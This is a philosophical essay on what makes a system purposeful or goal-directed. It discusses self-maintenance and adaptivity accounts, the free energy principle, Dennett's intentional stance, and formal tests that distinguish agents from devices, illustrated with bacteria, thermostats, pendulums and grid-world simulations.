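Autonomy alone also gives a coarse standard, since a system either holds together or falls apart. By that standard, a starving bacterium that is still intact is doing as well as a well-fed one. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, which he defined as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings when it is close enough to the limit of viability. The system distinguishes tendencies that would carry it towards the limit from those that would carry it away, and weakens or reverses the dangerous ones before they carry it past the limit.

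Suppose a bacterium collapses when its energy store falls to 10 units. One bacterium has 30 units but is losing 4 a minute, so it has five minutes left. Another has only 20 units but is gaining 1 a minute. The first is in more danger even though it has more energy. If it can slow the loss to 1 unit a minute, it will have 20 minutes to find food, and finding some will turn the loss into a gain. Its situation can therefore get better or worse for it long before it dies.

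An engineer could build similar regulation into a heating system that starts the boiler early when a house is cooling quickly towards freezing. Frozen pipes would be bad for the household, but the controller would keep working. Adaptivity seems to give a system a purpose of its own only when crossing the limit it avoids would end the system's existence, so adaptivity must be combined with autonomy.

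Barandiaran and Moreno argue that an autonomous system is not necessarily adaptive. They think a basic metabolism may be enough for purpose and function to arise, but that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that can vary partly independently of the rest of the system. Movement is one of the simplest examples, since a bacterium can change direction without first changing how it digests its food. This resembles the independence that Nagel's condition requires between a heater and the room it warms.

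Dretske's magnetic bacterium shows how this view differs from the teleosemantic one. On the self-maintenance view, the bacterium fails when it follows a bar magnet upwards, whatever its internal magnets have the function of indicating, because it enters water where it cannot maintain itself. A bacterium assembled by chance a minute earlier would fail in the same way. The case also fits Di Paolo's phrase "in some circumstances", since the same steering keeps the bacterium alive when no bar magnet is nearby.

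### Closure of constraints

A constraint limits or channels a process. A container's wall constrains the liquid inside it, and an enzyme directs a chemical reaction without being used up. In most machines, the constraints come from outside the process. The cylinder of a car engine channels the force of the burning fuel, but the fuel does not make or repair the cylinder.

Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an organism's constraints depend on one another, an arrangement called closure of constraints. For example, a bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes in place, and the enzymes direct the reactions that renew the membrane. They conclude that an organism determines itself, since its activity helps produce the conditions for its own existence. The membrane is there partly because of what it does, as Wright's formula for functions requires,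 but the explanation lies within the life of one bacterium.

Some circles of causes lack this property. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back, so each stage depends on another. But the mountains that force damp air upwards would still be there if the rain stopped. Nave therefore thinks that the usual enactive definition of autonomy, as closure among processes, is too weak. She adopts closure of constraints because it requires a living thing's structure and activity to depend on each other.

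In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) had already used closure to define functions. They also required a self-maintaining system to be differentiated, meaning that its parts contribute to the system in different ways.

Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, has since argued that closure of constraints focuses too narrowly on how a system produces its parts. He grounds purpose in the ability of living things to control their internal processes and behaviour to maintain themselves. This account suits the swimming bacterium, because turning towards food produces no part of the bacterium but is much more obviously purposeful than the slow renewal of its membrane.

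### Flames, storms and pilot lights

A candle flame melts wax, which rises through the wick, vaporises and burns, supplying the heat that melts more wax. Each process enables another, and the flame does not relight if someone blows it out. A hurricane also sustains itself for a time. Water vapour from a warm sea condenses and releases heat, the heated air rises, and the winds drawn in beneath it increase evaporation. Both seem to meet the definition of autonomy as a precarious network of processes, but few people would say that a hurricane's purpose is to keep blowing.

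Closure of constraints gives a better but not decisive result. The flame does not make its wick, and eventually destroys it. But it does create an upward air current that draws in fresh oxygen, so it produces at least one of its own constraints. Mossio and Bich think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology achieves full closure. They accept that it is controversial whether self-organising systems like the flame have a simpler form of self-determination.

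García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, makes a similar objection using autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up that same reaction. He argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of self-production but no purpose. He prefers a theory called teleodynamics, in which several self-organising processes are linked so that each restrains the others' tendency to destroy the conditions they need. A candle flame on its own has no such restraint, so it burns until the wax runs out.

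Adaptivity excludes the flame more clearly. When the wax runs low, the flame shrinks and burns less of it because less vapour reaches the flame. This could look like rationing, but the flame has no separate part that detects the shortage and could have responded differently.

A pilot light in an old gas boiler is a harder case. The flame heats a sensor, which generates a current that holds the gas valve open. If the flame goes out, the sensor cools and the valve shuts. The flame therefore keeps its own gas supply open, but the purpose belongs to the household, which does not want the house to fill with gas. Closure of constraints excludes the pilot light because the flame maintains only the valve's position, not the valve itself, which was made in a factory.

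Self-production therefore matters more than Bich's revision might suggest. Control can make a system's behaviour directed, but the boiler also has control. Defenders of this view can say that the bacterium's end is its own because the bacterium produces its own parts.

### From staying alive to finding a toy

Much of what animals do has little to do with repairing their cells. Barandiaran and Rama extend self-maintenance to behaviour through habits. They compare a habit to a river that carves the bed which then channels its water, because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the habit easier to repeat. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But a large web of habits that depend on one another can form an identity, and an action can then be good or bad for the web as a whole.

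On their account, a goal is a temporary attractor within this web. They imagine a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, which bends under the ball and so changes where it can roll next. The agent's activity shapes the blanket, and reshapes it when the agent reaches a goal. The ball does not represent the agent. Goals also form a hierarchy. For example, someone may look in a cupboard to find a glass, and want the glass in order to have a drink.

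Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for genuine goal-directed behaviour:

- Initiation: a goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, but does bend down to pick it up.
- Modulatory execution: the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and change its method when something blocks the way. These abilities are close to Nagel's persistence and plasticity.
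- Termination: what happens at the end must depend on whether the agent has reached the goal. After success, the agent moves on to something else. After failure, it adjusts its method, tries another or gives up for a different goal that makes sense in the light of the failure.

The last requirement rules out a faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle forever and a robot that stops when its instructions run out. It also requires success and failure to lead to different behaviour, which attractors alone do not.

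Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the requirements with a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby searches in A again. If goals were only attractors, A would be the baby's goal on that trial, and searching there would not be a mistake.

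Barandiaran and Rama attribute the mistake to a lack of coordination between two patterns of behaviour. The earlier searches have left a strong tendency to move towards A, which outweighs the short-term memory of the toy in B. Several experiments fit this explanation. Babies make the mistake more often after more trials with A, and less often if they search while standing up. They do not make it reliably when they only have to look towards the toy. After searching in the wrong place, they look more at the people around them, which suggests that they had expected to find the toy there.

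There is less evidence about what babies do next, because experimenters usually restart the trial. Psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that some babies go straight on from A to B. That would be the clearest sign that these babies were looking for the toy and not just repeating a movement.

These results support describing the baby as seeking the toy, but they do not show that its goal comes from self-maintenance. A defender of active inference could say that the baby prefers to have the toy and has a poor model of where it is. Barandiaran and Rama put maintaining the whole web of habits at the top of their hierarchy, and it is hard to see how a baby wants a toy for that purpose.

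### The pendulum, the power grid and the bacterium

Nave first objects to the free energy principle that, if surviving means staying among probable states, the principle applies to anything stable. Nave says this kind of stability could be shared by "pendulums and people alike". A defender of the principle must then either treat talk of purposes as only a useful form of description or accept that pendulums have purposes too.

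One possible reply is that living things keep moving among their probable states, as body temperature does over the course of a day, while a pendulum settles down. Friston suggested in 2013 that this circulation might hold the key to characterising life. In the notation that Nave discusses, the average change in a system's state x is

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x)

Here ℑ is surprisal and ∇ℑ is its slope. The Γ term, the dissipative flow, carries the system towards states with lower surprisal. The Q term, the solenoidal flow, carries it around states of equal surprisal. Random disturbances continually push the system back up the slope.

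A pendulum jostled at random by the air has both flows. Let a be its angle and v its velocity, in units that make the surprisal (a² + v²)/2 plus a constant. For small swings, the angle changes at rate v and the velocity at rate −a − γv, where γ is the friction. The swing, (v, −a), changes surprisal at rate av − va = 0, so it is pure circulation. Friction changes surprisal at rate −γv², which is never positive. The pendulum therefore circulates among equally probable states while friction pulls it towards more probable ones. Nave makes the same point about planetary orbits and the water cycle.

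She thinks more complexity does not help either. Her example is the control centre that balances Britain's electricity grid. It forecasts demand and can have a Welsh power station release water from a mountain reservoir when people across the country make coffee at once. It also depends on its own success, because it needs electricity and its backup generators can run for only a limited time.

But if the power fails, the centre's transistors and copper wires stay as they are, and it can start again once the power returns. Nave contrasts this with a cell, whose enzymes and membrane disintegrate without the activity they make possible. She concludes that only a system like the cell has its own existence as the goal of its operations.

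The contrast is less sharp than it seems. A cell can stop and start again, as bacteria do when laboratories revive them after years in a freezer, and copper wires slowly corrode. She could more safely say that a working bacterium makes its own replacement parts, whereas the control centre needs engineers to repair it.

Nave also objects that the free energy principle describes only systems whose probabilities stay the same over time. Someone who watched her for a few weeks would often see her drinking coffee and almost never see her doing a handstand at the bottom of a loch. If the principle were true of her, her behaviour would follow the same pattern for the rest of her life. She argues that organisms depend on changes in what they can do, and that nobody can list these changes in advance. In her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, she argues that the purposeful behaviour of living things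 goes beyond what the principle can capture.

### "Mere" and "adaptive" active inference

Kiverstein and colleagues agree that the free energy principle applies to pendulums. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other through it until they swing in time, and a theorist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions that minimise expected free energy, so it can change its relation to its surroundings instead of just responding to them.

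Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of a simulated bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues published in 2020. The bacterium chooses between running and tumbling. When it predicts that running will bring little food, it tumbles and learns what tumbling does. Once it has little more to learn, tumbling becomes less valuable than running, and it runs again. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that a fall in free energy signals to the agent that it is doing well, and a rise signals that it is in danger. This would give the agent the sensitivity to tendencies that Di Paolo requires.

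If the modellers had made the simulated bacterium prefer acid, its free energy would have fallen as it swam into acid. But acid would harm a real bacterium whatever preference the modellers chose.

Kiverstein and colleagues also sketch how the mathematics might describe autonomy. They use a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes a system's inside and outside statistically independent once those states are known. Each process in an organism would have its own blanket. One process would enable another by keeping its inputs within the range it "expects", as the lungs do for the heart by supplying it with oxygenated blood. Nave had already objected that theorists can draw such a blanket around an organism only once they know how it is organised, since its material is always changing. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that their picture of mutually supporting processes fits her own description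 of organisms, but they leave formal models to future research.

Even if the models work, the distinction between "mere" and "adaptive" does not match the one Nave needs. A self-driving car that scored its routes by expected free energy would count as adaptive, while a bacterium that responded to food without comparing possible actions would count as "mere", like the pendulums. Nave would group the car with the pendulums and separate the bacterium from both.

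Kiverstein and colleagues partly accept this. They admit that the simulated bacterium has no body to maintain, so it may model autonomy without being autonomous. They also say that the free energy principle needs enactive science to explain how anything can matter to a system. They therefore disagree with Nave mainly about whether the mathematics can describe a self-maintaining agent, and less about whether minimising free energy is enough to make one.

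### Symmetry and history

Two groups of critics argue that the mathematics cannot even do that. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2021) examined simple systems with linear equations and random noise, reasoning that if the principle's assumptions failed there, they would be unlikely to hold in more complicated cases. Kiverstein and colleagues report that Aguilera's group found the principle works for these systems only if no solenoidal flow links the inside directly to the outside. Aguilera's group argued that the interaction between the system and its surroundings must then be fully symmetrical.

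An adaptive organism needs an asymmetrical relation to its surroundings, in which only the organism regulates the exchange. A bacterium, for example, changes course to find sugar. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, the principle fits too few systems to describe agents, whereas Nave objects that it fits too many. These objections are compatible, because a loose verbal version of the principle could apply to almost anything stable while the exact equations applied to very little.

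Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer (2022) object that a system which always returns to the same steady state keeps no record of its history. If the heating controller with a gain of 0.5 runs in one room that starts at 16 degrees and another that starts at 24, both are within 0.004 degrees of the set point after ten steps, and nobody could tell from their temperatures which had been colder. By contrast, embryos become adults, and people learn skills that let them act in new ways. Di Paolo and colleagues think adaptivity consists in such changes, which alter the states available to the organism.

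Kiverstein and colleagues answer that an agent which both explores and pursues its preferences will not settle into one state. Its dynamics will be "metastable", meaning that it forms patterns of activity and then leaves them, so its past can affect what it does next. They also argue, against Aguilera and colleagues, that a model can be an idealisation. A real organism may break the model's assumptions for a while and still meet them on average over a long period.

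Scientists often learn from idealised models, so a false assumption does not make a model useless. But this reply is weaker when the question is what makes something an agent. If adaptivity happens during the periods when the assumptions fail, a model that is accurate only on average leaves out what it was meant to explain. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built the metastable models that could settle the matter.

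### Goals that harm survival

If purpose begins in self-maintenance, goals that damage the system need explaining. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss smoking, a habit that sustains itself because each cigarette strengthens the processes that lead to the next. The habit does nothing to keep the smoker alive and may well harm her. Because they distinguish maintaining a habit from maintaining the body, they can say that lighting a cigarette succeeds by the standard of the habit but fails by that of the body.

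This explains how a harmful goal is possible, but not which standard is the smoker's own. If she wants to give up, her habit still pulls her towards a cigarette, against her purpose. Barandiaran and Rama could judge the habit by its effect on her other habits. But smoking might fit very well with her morning coffee, her breaks at work and her friendships, and wanting to give up might upset all of them. Her other habits would then count in favour of smoking, whatever she wanted.

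Self-sacrifice is harder to explain. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and the sting helps protect the hive. Mossio and Bich allow that closure might exist in systems larger than one organism, such as symbioses and ecosystems. If a hive also qualifies, the sting could serve the hive's self-maintenance. But defence would then be the hive's purpose, which leaves open whether the bee has any purpose in stinging.

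Appealing to a larger self-maintaining system does not explain the purpose of someone who drowns trying to save a stranger. Her death ends her habits as well as her metabolism, and she and the stranger may not belong to any common system that the rescue maintains. She is not mistaken about how to stay alive, since she may know the risk. Her purpose is to save the stranger, and she achieves it if the stranger lives, even if she dies.

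A defender could make the weaker claim that self-maintenance might explain how living things first came to have ends, even if not every later end serves it. A creature that must eat to survive has something at stake, and evolution, learning and social life could develop other concerns from that one. This allows for the rescuer, but it no longer explains what makes saving the stranger her goal. Precariousness may not be necessary for having purposes, either. If someone miraculously became impossible to harm and her body no longer needed food, air or repair, she could presumably still want to hear a favourite song and be disappointed when the radio broke.

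## The interpretive view that purpose is a useful description

A friend of the woman with the broken radio could predict that she would look for another radio or ask a neighbour to hum the tune. The friend would need to know only that the woman wants to hear the song and thinks a radio will play it, not how her body works or where her taste in music came from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on predictions like this one. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it did is a reliable way to predict what it will do.

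### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's materials. From the design stance, we assume that the system works as it should, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing its circuits. From the intentional stance, we work out what beliefs and desires the system ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them.

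The intentional stance is justified only if it predicts behaviour better than a simpler description does. Dennett considered the objection that the stance would apply even to a lectern, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but anyone could predict that without it.

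Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's other examples: a stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays games. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so an observer gains little by choosing one over the other. For the computer, they use AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its neural networks plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Under the active inference view, the same network would count as merely reactive.

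In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett pointed out that little connects an ordinary thermostat with temperature in particular. With different attachments, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose an engineer gives it an eye to see people shivering and an ear to hear them say they are cold. Each addition leaves fewer things that the device could be regulating. A warm lamp beside its sensor might no longer fool it, because it could check the sensor's reading against the shivering. Dennett thought that enough such additions would produce a system with real beliefs about heat, and that no single addition would mark the change.

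### Patterns that are there to be found

Dennett held that purposes can depend on a stance and still be real. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares. He argued that they would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements, or a spoken instruction, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

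In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett counts a pattern as real when a description that uses it is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if the description makes some mistakes. His examples are pictures of black and white bars with varying amounts of noise. If such a picture has 900 dots, nine of them wrong, listing every dot takes 900 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so a short rule for drawing the bars and a list of the nine mistakes take little more than 90 bits. If a random half of the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in behaviour. He also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right.

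Critics have objected that taking a stance is itself a purposeful act. If the dog has purposes only because a person interprets it as having them, the person needs an interpreter too, and so on without end. Defenders reply that the dog's behaviour would be predictable from the intentional stance even if nobody were there to predict it, much as a lump of sugar is soluble while it stays dry. This answers the objection, but it makes the view less interpretive than its name suggests, because whether the dog has purposes then depends mostly on a fact about the dog.

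### Levin's cells and tissues

The biologist Michael Levin applies the stance to cells and tissues. In one experiment, he and his colleagues disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, jaws and nostrils formed in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, these organs moved along unusual paths and mostly ended up in their normal positions. Levin describes the tissue as having the goal of forming a normal face and reaching it from an unfamiliar starting point. This is an example of Nagel's plasticity in bodily development rather than in an animal's behaviour.

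Other experiments used planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Levin's group briefly disrupted electrical communication between cells in a fragment, which then grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had changed their genes. Levin compares this to changing a thermostat's setting instead of rewiring it. He argues that researchers should find out how much agency a system has by trying different ways to change what it does, from rebuilding its parts to resetting its goals or training it, and seeing which ones work. He considers it a distraction to ask whether the tissue "really" has a purpose.

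The stance has been useful here because it led researchers to look for a stored target that they could change. But a simpler description also fits the two-headed worms. A network of cells with two stable electrical patterns would stay in the second pattern after a push, as a light switch stays down, and might grow two heads for that reason. The moving organs in the tadpoles are better evidence for a goal than the worms, because the tadpole tissue corrected an error it had probably never faced before.

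### Comparing an agent with a device

Bayes' rule can make "useful for prediction" exact. Suppose an animal moves around a grid, one cell at a time, in any of four directions. At every step, exactly one direction leads towards some food, and the animal chooses it ten times in a row. An animal moving at random would do this with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. An animal that seeks the food and picks the right direction nine times in ten would do it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The moves are about 366,000 times more probable if the animal is seeking the food, so an observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a goal should now give odds of about 366 to 1 in favour.

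These odds compare the goal only with random movement. If the food lay due east, a device that simply moves east nine times in ten would also produce the ten moves with a probability of 0.35, so the moves don't help the observer tell whether the animal is pursuing the food or is just such a device.

A detour would help the observer tell a food-seeker from the device. Suppose the food is just behind a wall that the animal can pass only at its northern end, and the shortest route is two moves north, two east and two south. A food-seeker follows this route with a probability of 0.9⁶. The device moves north only one time in 30, and south equally rarely, so it follows the route with a probability of 0.9² × (1/30)⁴. Each of the four moves north or south favours the food-seeking hypothesis by 27 to 1, and all four together favour it by about 531,000 to 1. A critic could still propose a device that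 follows walls. If the observer then moved the food, the critic would have to add another rule, while the food-seeking hypothesis would stay the same.

Orseau and colleagues built a general version of this test. They define a device by the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal that its outputs serve. Their observer starts by giving the two kinds of explanation equal probability. In a simulated grid with four coloured balloons, a device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rule tables. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes.

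A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was classed as an agent rather than a device, at odds of about 940 to 1. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was classed as an agent at odds of almost 100,000 to 1, because its route was so hard to explain without the balloon. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classed as a device at odds of hundreds of millions to 1, and one that turned whenever it met a wall was also very clearly classed as a device.

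Whether the wall-follower counts as an agent depends on which goals the researchers allowed, and the only candidates were the four balloons. If "stay near the walls" had been on the list, the agent hypothesis would have done much better. In another trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. Orseau and colleagues found that this same path was overwhelmingly an agent's if their observer allowed for changes of goal, but was better explained by a device if the observer did not.

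They also tested the method on 100 random moves, and it gave a probability of 0.92 that a device had produced them. But both explanations were poor. On their scale, where lower is better, the device explanation scored 141.6 and the agent explanation 144.1, while a model giving every move a probability of one in four would have scored 138.6. Comparing two hypotheses only shows which is better, so a system can look like a device or an agent even when neither description is good.

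To extend the test beyond small grids, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter programs a higher prior probability, so that each extra bit of length halves it. But a program for a device can include a planner. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the planner's length to the description, however much behaviour the observer sees. They therefore consider a prior that also penalises long computations. This prior would not penalise the planning in agent descriptions, so it could make everything look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. Some verdicts are still better than others, because the observer can be wrong about what the system will do next.

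### Reading a physical system as a reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead look inside the system. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, they ask when an observer can treat a system's physical states as beliefs. The observer chooses a model of the world and a map from each state of the system to a set of probabilities. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the new state maps to the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

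One of their examples is a counter that stores how many more times it has received one input than another. Suppose an observer treats the inputs as heads and tails, and interprets the counter as working out whether a coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three. At a count of 2, the odds in favour of the first coin are 4 to 1. Another head raises the count to 3 and the odds to 8 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. But the observer could equally have chosen coins that land heads nine times in ten or one time in ten. A count of 2 would then mean odds of 81 to 1, and the interpretation would still be consistent. The inputs may also not come from a coin at all. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the dynamics alone cannot show which interpretation is correct, though a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history might.

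The condition rules out some interpretations. If the counter stops at 10, another head leaves its state unchanged when the odds should double, so neither coin interpretation fits. Every system has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn, but a system with finitely many states can have a richer one only if some inputs make some changes of state impossible. This requirement is hard for a brain to meet strictly, because a little noise could make almost any change possible. The theory covers only exact Bayesian reasoning, and an approximate version might have a weaker requirement.

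A reasoner of this kind has no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, add goals by requiring the system's outputs to be the best actions for some goal, given the beliefs the observer attributes to it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world.) They contrast their test with Dennett's. He asked whether the intentional stance improves predictions, while they assume the observer already knows the physics and ask whether the beliefs and goals are consistent with that physics. The beliefs can be false, since the actions only have to be best in the world the system supposedly believes in. The rewards need not exist outside the interpretation.

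*Formalising the Intentional Stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) returns to outward behaviour, describing a system only by the outputs it would give for any series of inputs. It pairs the system with an imaginary environment that includes a success signal, and counts the system as rational if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once. The paper proves that for any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment of this kind in which no other behaviour does as well.

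The proof uses an environment that anyone could construct, in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. A clock could thus "believe" that it must tick exactly as it does or fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues call their result a "no-go theorem" of sorts for the hope that agents' behaviour has some special feature. In *Formalising the Intentional Stance 2*, the companion paper that contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that the work calls into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

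The theorem does not quite refute Orseau and colleagues, because their argument needs only some goals to be simpler or more probable than others, and it allows systems that aren't agents to fit a goal too. The clock's strange belief restates its whole behaviour as a goal, so it would be very long and would predict nothing that a list of the clock's movements did not. McGregor and colleagues agree that such an attribution would rarely be worth making, but admit that they cannot yet use their framework to tell which attributions are better. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits on a real system's memory and computing power.

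Those limits can make a random policy better than any fixed one. Without them, some fixed policy always does at least as well, because a random policy is a mixture of fixed policies and can do no better than the best of them. For example, a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed a turning may do best to turn off with a certain probability each time he reaches one. The random tumbling of a bacterium may have a similar explanation.

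Their framework also shows why an observer cannot work out an agent's beliefs and goals separately. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that an agent has already succeeded, but it cannot tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it has not, action B would bring the first. The agent needs only one success, so it should choose B. An observer who didn't realise that one success was enough would conclude from this choice that the agent thought it had probably failed.

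### Every good regulator has a model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof established less than that. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version, in which an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

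Their proof starts from a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. A system is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that it never leaves once it is in one of them. For example, an imaginary heater warms a room by one degree at each step when it is on and lets it cool by one degree when it is off. It switches off when the room reaches 22 degrees and on again when the room reaches 20, so the temperature keeps moving between 20 and 22. An observer can say that the heater "believes" the room is at 20 or 21 degrees when it is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. After each sensor reading, the heater's new "belief" is true. Since all these temperatures are acceptable, the heater also "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

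But the observer chose the acceptable range. The heater would be just as good a regulator if the range were 20 to 22 degrees or 10 to 30. Virgo and colleagues write that the norms and beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". They add, citing Dennett (1991), that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, and Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take that belief seriously. At the other extreme, a detective's state changes with every clue, and what she does next depends on what she has found out. Virgo and colleagues suggest that systems can be "intertwined" with their surroundings to a greater or lesser degree, but they have not yet defined a measure of this.

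Virgo and colleagues look to other accounts of purpose to decide which conditions are acceptable. For a robot, the conditions could come from the designer's specification. For an organism, they could represent a biologist's hypothesis about its evolutionary history, or they could be all the conditions in which the organism still exists. The theorem shows how to attribute beliefs once someone has supplied a goal.

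### The Watt governor

The Watt governor is a mechanical device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve and slows the engine. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor does its job without representing anything. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, a computer doing the same job would begin by measuring the flywheel's speed, whereas the governor contains no symbols that stand for the speed. The paper suggests that people resist calling the governor's parts representations mostly because they act on one another by force.

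In 2020, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg redescribed the governor as performing active inference. Close to its usual running speed, an engine with a governor behaves much like the heating controller with a gain of 0.5, returning to its settled speed after a disturbance. A theorist can therefore write down a generative model in which this speed is the expected one, and treat the movement of the balls and the valve as lowering free energy. This description doesn't change how the engine works. If the governor, van Gelder's example of a system without representations, can perform inference in this sense, then the equations' fit to a brain is weak evidence that the brain makes predictions.

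### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

In 2022, Bruineberg and other colleagues extended the criticism to Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries that some theorists draw around organisms and their parts. Markov blankets began as a tool for working with statistical models. Bruineberg's group argued that some users of the free energy principle had treated them, without enough justification, as real boundaries between organisms and the world, such as a cell membrane or the surface of a brain.

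Suppose that in a model, a visitor makes a doorbell ring and the ringing makes a dog bark. Someone who already knows whether the bell rang learns nothing more from the barking about whether there is a visitor. The bell is then a Markov blanket between the barking and the visitor, but it is not the dog's physical boundary. If the modeller adds that the dog can also smell visitors, the blanket has to include the smell as well as the bell, even though the dog and the house have not changed.

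Friston and his colleagues reply that they derive the blanket from a system's dynamics, that is, from which influences are present and which are absent, and don't read boundaries off just any model. In 2022, Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston also answered the charge of mistaking the map for the territory. They said that the principle describes how things look as if they were maps of their surroundings, which does not require anyone to confuse the description with the thing described. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it helps less with purpose, because the governor also looks as if it were a map of its surroundings.

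*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on the 2022 criticism, offers a more useful reply. It accepts that, from an observer's point of view, the governor *is* a model of its surroundings, but denies that the governor *has* one. A brain may have a model that it uses to make inferences, which might explain how it can imagine things or consider what would have happened otherwise. The commentary proposes that scientists are justified in saying that a system has a model if the hypothesis leads to testable predictions they would not otherwise have made.

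By this standard, an engineer should learn something new about steam engines from calling the governor an inference machine, and it is hard to think what that could be. The hypothesis might predict that a dog will search for a lost trail where the scent is most likely to be informative, even if its quarry smells stronger elsewhere. Defenders who appeal to temporal depth narrow the range of purposeful systems in a similar way. But Dennett asked for testable predictions too. With this reply, defenders can still claim that brains have models, but not that the free energy principle alone could establish this.

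### The principle as an instrument only

The philosopher Thomas van Es argues in *Tools for Thought* (2021) that users of the free energy principle confuse two meanings of "model": a model that scientists build of an organism, and a model that the organism itself uses to get around. A meteorologist's model of a storm contains probabilities, but nobody concludes that the storm calculates them. Van Es thinks the literature's use of the word supports only the first meaning, and that anyone who wants the second must argue for it separately. He also objects that the realist reading generates too many models.

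In a chapter written with Inês Hipólito, Van Es sorts interpretations of the principle by whether they treat its models as real parts of the organism and whether they treat them as representations. They conclude that only instrumentalism, the view that the models are tools for scientists, is tenable. If they are right, whether the brain's models represent anything is no longer a pressing question for cognitive science, because the models belong to the scientists. Van Es remains a realist about the weaker claim that the states of organisms and their surroundings vary together.

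One can be an instrumentalist about the free energy principle without holding Dennett's view of purpose, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. Van Es, an enactivist, recommends using the principle within an account that explains behaviour by an organism's body, surroundings and history. He can therefore treat the equations as only a tool and still hold that the organism's concerns are real. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were real patterns, whatever equations scientists used to describe them. The instrumentalist argument removes one reason for attributing purposes to governors, but it doesn't show that dogs have none. Nor does it rule out that some systems, such as programs written to do so, really compute free energy.

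### Can a description that fits nearly everything attribute a purpose?

By Bayes' rule, if a purposeful system and a purposeless one are both certain to fit some description, finding that a system fits it doesn't change the odds that the system has a purpose. The mere fact that an observer can describe a dog as minimising surprise, or as the best solution to some problem, is therefore no evidence that the dog has a purpose. Nave's objection that the free energy principle covers pendulums as well as people supports the same conclusion.

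By contrast, a specific attribution such as "this dog is looking for the hare in the wood" rules out many things the dog might do, and it could easily be wrong. Almost any path across a field fits some goal, but very few fit this one. The general framework is like a grammar in which people can state both true and false sentences. Fitting every case is not an objection to the framework, but an attribution isn't true just because the framework allows it.

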